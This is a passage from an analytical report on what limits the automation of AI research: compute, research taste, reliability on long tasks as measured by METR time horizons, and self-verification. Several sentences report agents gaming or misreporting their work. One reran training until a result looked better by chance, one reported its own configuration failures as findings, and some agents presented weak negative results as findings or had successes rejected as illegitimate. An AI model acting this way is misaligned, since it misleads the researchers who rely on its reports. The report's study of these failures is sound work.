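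With a fixed supply of chips, though, sound experiments can add only so much. Suppose a company spends half of its experiment compute on runs made worthless by confounding, bugs or early stopping. Eliminating every such mistake would at most double the useful output of the same chips. In the earlier calibration, research effort had to rise almost twelvefold over 16 points of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Under Cotra's square-root rule, that takes about 140 times as much labour if compute stays the same, or about 70 times as much if its useful output doubles. Agents could in principle supply that much labour, but they also need chips to run on, and METR's apple-picking argument suggests that extra labour of the same quality soon stops helping.

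A different objection is that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. Nearly all of them give the agent a score to raise, while a researcher often has to work out what to measure. An agent that excels at raising a given score might struggle to decide what to measure.

This objection is weaker for AI research, because much of the field does consist of raising a number, such as how well a model predicts text for a given amount of compute. METR expects that some frontier work takes few resources to check, including improvements to post-training and to the software that runs finished models. Methods developed on small problems can also work on large ones. Muon, an algorithm for updating a model during training, came out of the NanoGPT contest, and developers have since adopted it widely. The debugging test also counts against the objection, because the agent has to find the cause of a failure and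 cannot simply raise a score.

Researchers often cannot cheaply measure the result that matters. METR acknowledges that a new pretraining method may not show its true value until a company has spent millions of dollars on a large model. Anthropic's agents succeeded with small models, but their success did not transfer cleanly to production scale. In AI4AI-Bench, where agents could see only a proxy for the final test, more than two-fifths of attempts scored below the original code. Agents with a score to improve therefore still need good judgement about how well it reflects the result that matters.

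Company figures suggest that people are still heavily involved. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that its research was significantly faster with AI, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Claude writes a large share of the company's code, but this is weak evidence of how much of the research it leads, because a person may have planned every experiment that the code runs. How often people have to step in is a better measure, and at OpenAI they still did so in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed. If agents never needed such help, researchers would save a lot of time, but how much research sped up would still depend on whether the agents had experiments worth running.

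## Research taste

If two companies had the same chips and equally dependable agents, the one with better research taste would still progress faster. Progress per unit of experiment compute measures taste only if both companies carry out their experiments equally well, because the effect of an unnoticed bug could be mistaken for bad taste.

The training-order experiment requires several kinds of judgement that are all called research taste. Someone has to choose the problem, which means deciding that the order of the text is worth studying on chips that other projects could use. It helps to predict the result before running the experiment, for example by guessing whether a gain in small models will survive in large ones. The researcher must also notice what matters in the data, such as a gain that shrinks as the models get bigger. Finally, the researcher has to know when to drop the idea,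 which is when more runs would reveal too little to justify the compute, but not while a fixable bug might explain the failure. A person or an AI can be good at one of these and poor at another.

### What better choices are worth

Suppose two researchers each have enough compute for 100 experiments. The first picks ideas that succeed 2% of the time, and the second picks ideas that succeed 6% of the time. Each success raises algorithmic efficiency by 5%, and noise makes 5% of the bad ideas look like successes.

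| | 2% of ideas succeed | 6% of ideas succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 2 | 6 |
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | 10% | 34% |
| Chance of no success at all | 13% | 0.2% |
| Share of apparent successes that are real | 29% | 56% |

The first researcher would need three times the compute to keep up. More labour is a poor substitute, because under Cotra's square-root rule, tripling progress on the same chips takes nine times the labour. As the last row of the table shows, most of the first researcher's apparent discoveries are flukes, so that researcher also needs more skill at interpreting results, or more compute for repeat runs.

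Knowing when to stop an experiment matters about as much. If the first researcher could recognise every failing run halfway through, the same compute would be enough for 196 experiments and produce about four successes instead of two. But if stopping early also ended half of the runs that would have succeeded, the number of successes would fall back to two.

### Why many take taste for the last missing ability

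Part of the reasoning is elimination, because choosing and judging are most of what people at the companies still do.

The other part is that agents make chips the scarce input. When engineers were scarce, the amount of code people could write limited a company's list of untested ideas. Agents remove that limit. A company with 10,000 agents and compute for only 100 experiments gains nothing from another agent, but it gains a great deal from choosing the 100 better. In an early sign of this, Anthropic reports an explosion of new ideas, tools and initiatives among its staff, far more than the company has the capacity to pursue.

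Neither argument shows that taste would make acceleration self-sustaining. Even if taste is the last ability to arrive, it might give only a single boost. The strength of the feedback depends on how much better each new model's taste is than the previous model's.

### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model makes this question precise. In the simulation, a taste stage runs from the Automated Coder, a milestone whose expected date the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward by more than a year, to an AI whose taste matches the best human researcher's. Better coding matters less and less during this stage because experiment compute holds the project back. The core of the model is two equations:

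research effort = taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = research effort ÷ (algorithmic efficiency)^β

Throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Taste rises with effective compute, and m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If coding and the supply of chips stay fixed, effective compute grows only through algorithmic efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies taste by 2^m and the effort needed for the next doubling by 2^β. Progress speeds up if

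m > β

For example, suppose the effort needed rises by 50% with each doubling of efficiency. The next doubling takes about 6% less time if taste improves by 60% over the same period, but 7% longer if taste improves by only 40%. This is the earlier three-factor condition, assuming taste is the only part of research effort that responds to better AI.

The project calls the case where m exceeds β a "taste-only singularity", although the model also caps taste, so nothing becomes infinite. This case occurred in 38% of simulations, and in those the doublings got faster. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, and m was about 79% of β. Taste alone would therefore fall slightly short, but small changes to the inputs would reverse that result.

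Those inputs are mostly guesses. The model assigns the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, meaning the second gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment they select. The project estimated how fast AI taste improves by looking at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Beyond that range, the model has to assume how much further taste can improve, and nobody can check that assumption. Each standard deviation of human taste is worth a factor of about 1.5, and nine of them would multiply out to about 45 if the pattern continued, but experiments 45 times better than a typical researcher's may not exist. The model also treats a company's taste as the average over its remaining researchers, which probably understates the influence of the few people who set direction.

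Matching the best human researcher's taste would not be enough to sustain acceleration. Replacing median judgement with the best human judgement would multiply progress only once, by at most 3.7, and companies already let their best people make many of the big choices. Under the calibration from Cunningham and colleagues, research effort has to rise by about 17% with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to sustain acceleration. If taste had to supply all of that increase, AI would have to go from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's in eight to nine points, roughly half the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, and then keep improving at the same rate. Researchers could look for a change that large if they had a good test of taste.

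A rival forecast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), treats taste and software engineering as a single skill, so it predicts when AI will automate research but not how fast progress will be afterwards. One reason to merge the two is that they may lie on a spectrum, from small decisions inside a program to large ones about a whole project. If so, AI would acquire taste gradually as it handled larger decisions.

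### Ideas before and after someone carries them out

The first large test of AI's research ideas suggested that AI might develop research taste early. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Of these, 49 wrote a research idea and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. On average, reviewers rated the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84, but they rated the AI's ideas slightly lower on feasibility.

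The follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ideas worked. Each of 43 researchers received a randomly assigned idea, spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a four-page paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

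The models in these studies are now old, so the ranking may have changed. The finding about method is more likely to still hold. Experts who read a proposal could not reliably predict how good the idea would look after 100 hours of work, so a test that evaluates only proposals can badly overrate an AI's taste. The failed predictions also show the limits of the experts' own judgment.

### Choosing the next step

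Anthropic has tested smaller decisions, the kind a researcher makes many times a day. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, the researcher took a detour before the session got back on course. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to the detour and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the human's was better.

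Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, the 64% figure could be anywhere from about 56% to 72% because of sampling error alone.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the human had gone wrong, so the 64% does not mean that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. On another 127 moments, where the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every moment in a session were of one of these two kinds, the model would match the human overall only if the human had gone wrong in about two-thirds of them (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.5). Real sessions also contain many middling moments, which neither set covers.

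The increase from 51% to 64% is more informative, since all the models faced the same moments. It suggests that the models' judgement about next steps is improving within months. Still, nobody carried out the models' suggestions, and the judge was a Claude model that might favour Claude's style of reasoning. A company could also benefit from the model without handing over control. A researcher who asked it for a second opinion, and could usually recognise a better suggestion, would avoid many of the detours.

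### Judgement over a whole project

A research project is a long series of such decisions, and some early ones determine whether the later ones matter. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in credit for AI models, and chips for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

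The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions that closely matched the authors' own, so generating hypotheses was not the main problem. But they then ruled out those hypotheses using small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws during the project, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment.

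A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. Two papers is a very small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But the submissions were poor enough that these biases probably did not decide the outcome.

Agents that choose their own question are not compared with a human paper, but they show a similar weakness. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop, but gave them low ratings for novelty and generality. During development, the one or two sentences that set the research area affected the kind of research the agent produced, so people still influenced the choice of problem even though they did not pick the question.

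Epoch AI tested six models for the same abilities on 11 realistic tasks based on its own daily work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

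The November round tested newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to check and revise their work may not help much.

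The lack of any passes exaggerates AI's weakness. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the remaining tasks lean towards what AI does badly. They also include graphic design and writing, which have little to do with choosing training experiments. The 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal ECI scores is more relevant to research taste. It suggests that judgement does not simply follow general capability, so it is risky to predict taste from effective compute, as the AI Futures Model does.

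### Is taste tacit and slow to learn?

One explanation for these results is that taste is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing research and cannot fully write down. Researchers rarely publish failed experiments, and most papers omit the practical knowledge that Trehan and Chopra found missing in their agents. On this view, reading every textbook gives an AI a one-time boost, and further progress depends on its own experience. The boost loses value over time because intuitions about last year's models become less reliable as methods change.

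How quickly AI can develop research taste depends largely on how fast it gets feedback from experiments. A human researcher might see the results of a few dozen substantial experiments in a year, whereas thousands of AI agents could pool their results. This should let AI gain experience with small experiments much faster than any person. But a company trains only a few of its largest models each year, however many agents it has, so both humans and AI learn slowly about what works at full scale.

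Supporters of the tacit view may also overrate human taste. If experienced researchers could reliably recognise good ideas, the reviewers in Si and colleagues' first study should have foreseen more of the AI's weaknesses. Anthropic's improvement from 51% to 64% in five months is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI learns judgement slowly, at least for small decisions.

### Learning from past experiments

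If taste is partly prediction, a company can try to train it from records of past research results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, along with the results showing which idea worked better. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, combined it with an agent that looked up related papers, and tested the combined system on 1,585 pairs published after the base model's training data ended.

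The system picked the better idea 77% of the time, whereas OpenAI's o3, without such training, did no better than chance. On ideas in natural-language processing, the system scored 64.4% and a group of 25 human experts scored 48.9%. On unpublished ideas, some of which an AI had generated, the system scored 63.6%. That is much closer to chance than 77%, but these ideas are more like the ones whose results a company would want to predict.

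Even modest skill at predicting which ideas will succeed could be valuable. If 2% of 480 ideas would succeed, a screening model that keeps 60% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones would leave about 100, of which nearly 6% would succeed. The researcher with a 2% success rate could thus nearly match the one with 6% without having better ideas, as long as somebody or something supplied the 380 extra ideas that the model rejects.

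Published papers are a biased training set because they mostly report methods that outperformed existing ones. Companies have better data in their own logs, which include failures and gains that vanished at larger scale. A system trained on these logs learns which ideas resemble past successes. It may do well on the incremental changes that make up most AI research but badly on a new kind of model, for which there is no record. Choosing a problem is also harder to train than predicting a score, because nobody has a set of correct answers for which questions were worth asking.

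### Replacing taste with many cheap trials

AI may also not need much taste, because it can try nearly everything on a small scale. Suppose the researcher whose ideas succeed 2% of the time can run small trials that each use a hundredth of the compute of a full experiment. Half of the researcher's compute is now enough for 5,000 small trials, and the other half for 50 full experiments on ideas that pass them. If 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones pass, about a quarter of the ideas that pass are good. The 50 full experiments then yield about 12 successes, twice as many as the researcher with better taste achieved.

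The usefulness of small trials depends on how well they predict full-scale results. If the trials kept only 10% of the ideas that work at full scale, and still kept 5% of the bad ones, the researcher would get about two successes, the same as with no small trials. The researcher would also need 5,000 different ideas. When Si and colleagues had their AI system generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

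The best result for this approach comes from Anthropic's study of whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, with about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents probably spent several times as many hours as the two people did, which is the trade proposed in the argument for cheap trials. However, this small-model result did not transfer cleanly to production scale.

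Epoch AI's InnovationEval gave agents the harder problem of inventing a new post-training method. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of chip time (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers compared the results with a recent human paper that neither model had seen, on a method in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Because the compute was fixed and the researchers measured the gain, this test comes closer than the others to measuring taste as progress per unit of experiment compute.

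Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much it slowed down training, and Sol seems to have developed it by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 made no real gain and reran nearly identical training runs until one looked better by chance. The test covers only one human paper, which was presumably published because its method worked, so the typical human project would be easier to match.

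More trials do not help much if an agent keeps choosing the same kind. A LessWrong post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes attempts to speed up the training of a small image-recognition model. Two models each made training about 23% faster, mostly by shortening the schedule. Both had considered starting with smaller images and enlarging them later, but lacked the judgement to try it. Fable tried it and broke the record.

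Knowing the right idea may not be enough either. Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the paper's method and got the highest score of any model, but still scored below the paper. Fable 5.1 started on the same method, got several negative results and abandoned it. Better taste might have led it to suspect its code before giving up on the idea, but better coding skill would also have avoided the problem.

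## Reliability over tasks that take weeks

Current models can do nearly every step of the research loop at least some of the time, but they rarely complete a whole project. One explanation is that projects have many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 300 steps without a mistake in only 5% of attempts, compared with 74% for an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time. On this view, AI already has the skills for research and only needs to complete hundreds of steps without making an error it never recovers from.

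Most of the evidence comes from time horizons, which show how an agent's success falls as tasks get longer.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version. For most tasks, METR hires contractors, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent gets six tries at every task. METR then fits a curve to the results:

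chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take the contractors, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon also can't necessarily replace 12 hours of an employee's time. The contractors start each task with little background knowledge, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knew the project would often be quicker.

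Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed this mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use. Growth has since sped up, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days for the period after 2023.

### A constant failure rate

Ord offered a simple account of these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The reasoning, in Forethought's version of the paper, is that a task consists of a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. If the risk is the same throughout, success falls with length in the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

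chance of success = ½^(t ÷ h)

The formula gives an agent with a 16-hour horizon an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 5 hours. A project that would take a person 160 hours, or four working weeks, is ten half-lives long, so the agent would complete it about once in a thousand tries (2^10 = 1,024).

Now suppose that checks catch nine in ten failures early enough to fix them. The agent makes as many mistakes as before, but the rate of failures that end the project drops to a tenth. The half-life grows to 160 hours, and the agent completes the project half the time.

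### Why real agents depart from the model

METR's measurements do not fit the curve for a constant failure rate. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which should put its 80% horizon at nearly four hours, but METR measured about 1 hour 10 minutes. The gap is smaller for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, compared with the 44 minutes that a constant failure rate would predict.

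Ord has since given up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he adopts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one parameter, k:

chance of success = ½^((t ÷ h)^k)

If k is 1, the risk of failure per hour is constant, and if k is below 1, the risk is highest at the start and falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents and are about 0.37 for people. The table shows how much k matters for an agent, or a person, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

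| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 45 minutes |
| Success on a 160-hour project | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| The same project, if checks catch nine failures in ten | 50% | 76% | 85% |

The revised formula predicts an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for GPT-5, which is close to the measured value, and 1 hour 49 minutes for Opus 4.6, which is still too long. As models have improved, their failure rate has dropped at every length, but k has hardly changed. An agent with the same 50% horizon as a person would therefore still do worse on very long projects.

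The failure rate may decline because agents become less likely to fail as they work on a task, or because some tasks suit them better than others. In the second case, the successes on long tasks would come mostly from the kinds agents handle well. Hamilton's estimates come from comparing tasks of different lengths, with no record of when within a task an agent went wrong, so they can't distinguish the two explanations.

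METR's data on repeated tries suggest that this is a large part of the explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every try had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent would succeed in all six tries on only one task in 64. So a 50% success rate largely reflects tasks that GPT-5 could not do at all, even with fewer random slips. This counts against the claim that models already have every skill they need.

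The choice of curve matters most for very high success rates and very long projects, where nobody has much data. Ord notes that his preferred formula predicts a 99% success rate only on tasks one-twentieth as long as METR's formula does, and the data don't show which formula is right. If we make both formulas match the two measured horizons of Opus 4.6, Ord's gives it a 9% chance of completing a 160-hour project and METR's gives 18%. The constant-rate model gives about one in 10,000.

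### Where the measurements break down

METR updated its evidence in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

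One difficulty with tasks that last weeks is measuring how long they take people. In the task set METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and the rest had only estimates. Timing one person on a four-week project takes four weeks, and several people have to succeed before the average is reliable.

METR's tasks are also too short for recent models. Once an agent succeeds on most of the longest ones, METR can tell that its time horizon is long but not how long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours because the agent had achieved them illegitimately.

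ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and for human completion times based on few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A bias in the human times that grew with task length could still distort the trend, for instance if METR had given its hardest tasks to its best contractors.

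When tasks take humans ten times longer, they don't always get harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs steadily at greater lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Rapid progress from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks is poor evidence of how quickly models will get from tasks that take days to tasks that take weeks.

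Horizons also look much shorter on real work. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Nine months earlier, Opus 4.6 had reached a 50% horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

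METR had not measured those models, so Naam derived their METR-style figures from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The exact ratios are therefore doubtful. Some of the tasks that researchers hand over may also be impossible for anyone. But one would expect a large gap, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a researcher's request usually depends on earlier conversations and on how the company's code works.

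In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. A few difficult tasks close to real research may be more informative than a time horizon estimated at anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, but they make it harder to compare one generation of models with the next.

### Could repair outpace error?

The best argument for a threshold starts with the effect of checking. If an agent has a half-life of h without checking and then catches a share c of its fatal errors, its half-life becomes h ÷ (1 − c). If h is 16 hours, catching 90% of these errors raises the half-life to 160 hours, catching 99% raises it to 1,600 hours (most of a working year), and catching 99.9% raises it to about eight working years. Going from 99% to 99.9% is a small change in the agent's behaviour, but it makes the tasks the agent can complete ten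 times as long.

As long as a fixed share of errors is fatal, there is still a limit on how long a task an agent can reliably complete. The limit disappears if errors stay repairable and the agent repairs them faster than it makes them. Suppose it makes a mistake every ten hours and can find and fix one every eight. Mistakes never pile up for long, so a year-long project is no harder to keep free of lasting errors than a week-long one. If it instead makes a mistake every eight hours and fixes one every ten, 4 mistakes remain after 160 hours and 40 after 1,600. A modest improvement in either rate could be enough for an agent to stop accumulating mistakes.

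Unrepaired mistakes can also cause new ones. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps in models that answer without reasoning first. When Qwen3, a Chinese model, reasoned first, its accuracy stayed relatively stable up to the hundredth turn. An agent that falls behind may therefore make mistakes faster, which would sharpen the dividing line. The paper also warns that asking a model to reconsider its answers can make correct ones wrong. An agent that fixes nine errors but introduces five has only four fewer errors, so a test of self-repair has to count both.

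This argument has two weak points when applied to AI research. First, an agent cannot repair a mistake it never notices, and a confounded experiment can look sound, so reliability depends on the agent's ability to check its own work. Second, repairing a mistake does not recover the compute already used. An agent that discovers in the third week that its training text contained the test questions can start again, but it has lost three weeks of experiment compute. With a fixed supply of chips, such an agent could work on a project of any length and still have enough compute for only a few mistakes of this size.

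Even an agent that passed this threshold would not necessarily make progress self-sustaining. Most research projects last weeks or months, so once agents can complete those, extending their horizon from one year to ten adds little to research effort. But in the calibration from Cunningham and colleagues, self-sustaining progress requires research effort to rise by about 17% with every further ECI point. Reliability could raise research effort a great deal, but mostly while horizons are growing from hours to months.

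### Getting by with unreliable agents

A company might not need agents that can work reliably for weeks if it can divide long projects into short tasks. Suppose it splits the 160-hour project into 40 four-hour pieces. With a constant failure rate and a 16-hour half-life, an agent completes each piece 84% of the time. If someone checks every piece and has agents redo the failures, the project takes only about 19% more work than if nothing had failed. With k at 0.6, which makes short tasks riskier, it takes about 35% more. Either is a small burden compared with waiting for an agent that can do the whole project in one go.

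Dividing the project helps only because each piece is checked. If nobody checks the pieces and the failure rate is constant, the chance of success stays at one in a thousand. If agents do fail most often near the start of a task, dividing the project without checks lowers that chance, because the agent has to start a new task for each piece.

Some projects are also hard to split into shorter tasks. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. AI research includes both kinds of work. Agents can train models of five sizes independently, but a researcher needs to know the whole history of the experiment to find out why the gain shrinks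 in the larger ones. Splitting projects therefore reduces the need for reliability but does not remove it, and someone still has to decide how to split them.

Running many tries in parallel can also make up for low reliability when success is easy to recognise. If an agent completes the project in 6% of tries, 46 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success. That might be cheap for software, but very expensive if every try involved training models. The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. GPT-5 had mixed results on only a third of the tasks, so unlimited tries and perfect checking would have raised its success rate from about half to about two-thirds. The remaining third needed a more capable model.

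Another objection is that reliability would not be enough, because long projects require learning along the way. After two months, a researcher knows which measurements are misleading and which colleague's code to distrust, and could redo the first week's work much better. An agent that made no mistakes but understood the problem no better on day 40 than on day one would finish the project without producing much of value. People's lower k fits this view, since it means their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, but a different mix of tasks could explain that too. Notes can partly replace memory, but an agent also has to act on what it has learned, which the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested largely failed to do.

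### How the trend moves forecast dates

Forecasts of automated research often extend the horizon trend, and their results depend heavily on small assumptions about its shape. In a February 2026 critique of the AI Futures Model, METR's Thomas Kwa singled out one of the model's 33 parameters, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which determines whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier than the one before. Changing this parameter alone could move the Automated Coder's date from 2028 to 2049.

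Some arithmetic shows how such a spread arises. The table starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and gives the date when the 50% horizon would reach each of three longer lengths.

| How the horizon grows | 160 hours (a working month) | 2,000 hours (a year) | 20,000 hours (ten years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling takes 129 days, each later one 10% less | April 2027 | January 2028 | June 2028 |
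| Every doubling takes 129 days | June 2027 | September 2028 | November 2029 |
| First doubling takes 129 days, each later one 10% more | August 2027 | September 2029 | May 2032 |
| Every doubling takes seven months | April 2028 | May 2030 | May 2032 |

The dates in the first three rows are only four months apart for tasks that take a working month, but almost four years apart for tasks that take ten years of work. Past measurements can hardly distinguish between the three, because their curves have barely separated at the task lengths METR can measure. The starting point is also uncertain. With a steady doubling time of 129 days, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 could move every date ten months earlier or five months later.

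If self-repair works as described above, that is a reason to expect the top row. Each increase in the share of errors an agent catches would lengthen its horizon by more than the last, so steady gains in skill would make the horizon double faster and faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January data, gives a reason to expect slower growth. It argues that the rapid growth since 2024 came from companies expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model trains by trying tasks and getting rewards for success. The post expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable part of a company's compute, because the company could then no longer increase it tenfold cheaply.

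A forecaster must also decide how reliable the agent has to be. METR says its 50% and 80% trends are very similar, but commenters on the post noticed that the 50% horizon had recently grown faster and suspected measurement noise. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon almost threefold, though METR changed its task set in between. Even if both now double every 129 days, the 80% horizon would not reach 160 hours until August 2028, 14 months after the 50% horizon.

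Kwa responded by building a simpler model with eight parameters and no time horizon. It predicts automation from algorithmic efficiency and from how much AI already helps researchers, which Kwa thinks people can estimate more directly. The median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is 2032, and it moves only to 2034 if ideas get harder to find at nearly the fastest rate Kwa considers plausible. The date is this stable partly because the model rules out accelerating horizon growth from the start and most of its inputs are educated guesses.

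Horizons also seem to be a poor guide to when research speeds up. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that models would need horizons of about six months to double the speed of AI companies' research, which they would reach in early 2028 at the current pace. But METR assessed that progress at Anthropic had already doubled in pace by October 2026, when the horizon on the 129-day trend would have been about 44 hours, a little over a working week. AI was not the only cause, and Anthropic's internal models may have been ahead of the public trend. Even so, agents that people supervise and correct seem to speed up research well before they can complete long projects alone.

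## Checking its own work and making its own training signal

Much of the work of supervising agents is deciding which results to accept. An AI system that could tell good work from bad without people could take over that job and use the same judgement to train itself. It would write its own tasks, attempt each one many times, grade the attempts and learn from the best. The improved system would then write harder tasks and repeat the process, so on this view self-verification is the capability that would make self-improvement self-sustaining.

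The idea relies on good answers being easier to recognise than to find. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. If recognising a good answer were no easier than finding one, a system would learn little from its grades that its answers didn't already reflect.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gap varies by field. It is typically large in mathematics and very small in grammar correction, and it may even reverse in healthcare, where a doctor can suggest a treatment in minutes but finding out whether it works can take years. A gap can also be too large to learn from, because a model that never succeeds has no good attempts to copy.

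### From answer keys to self-made tasks

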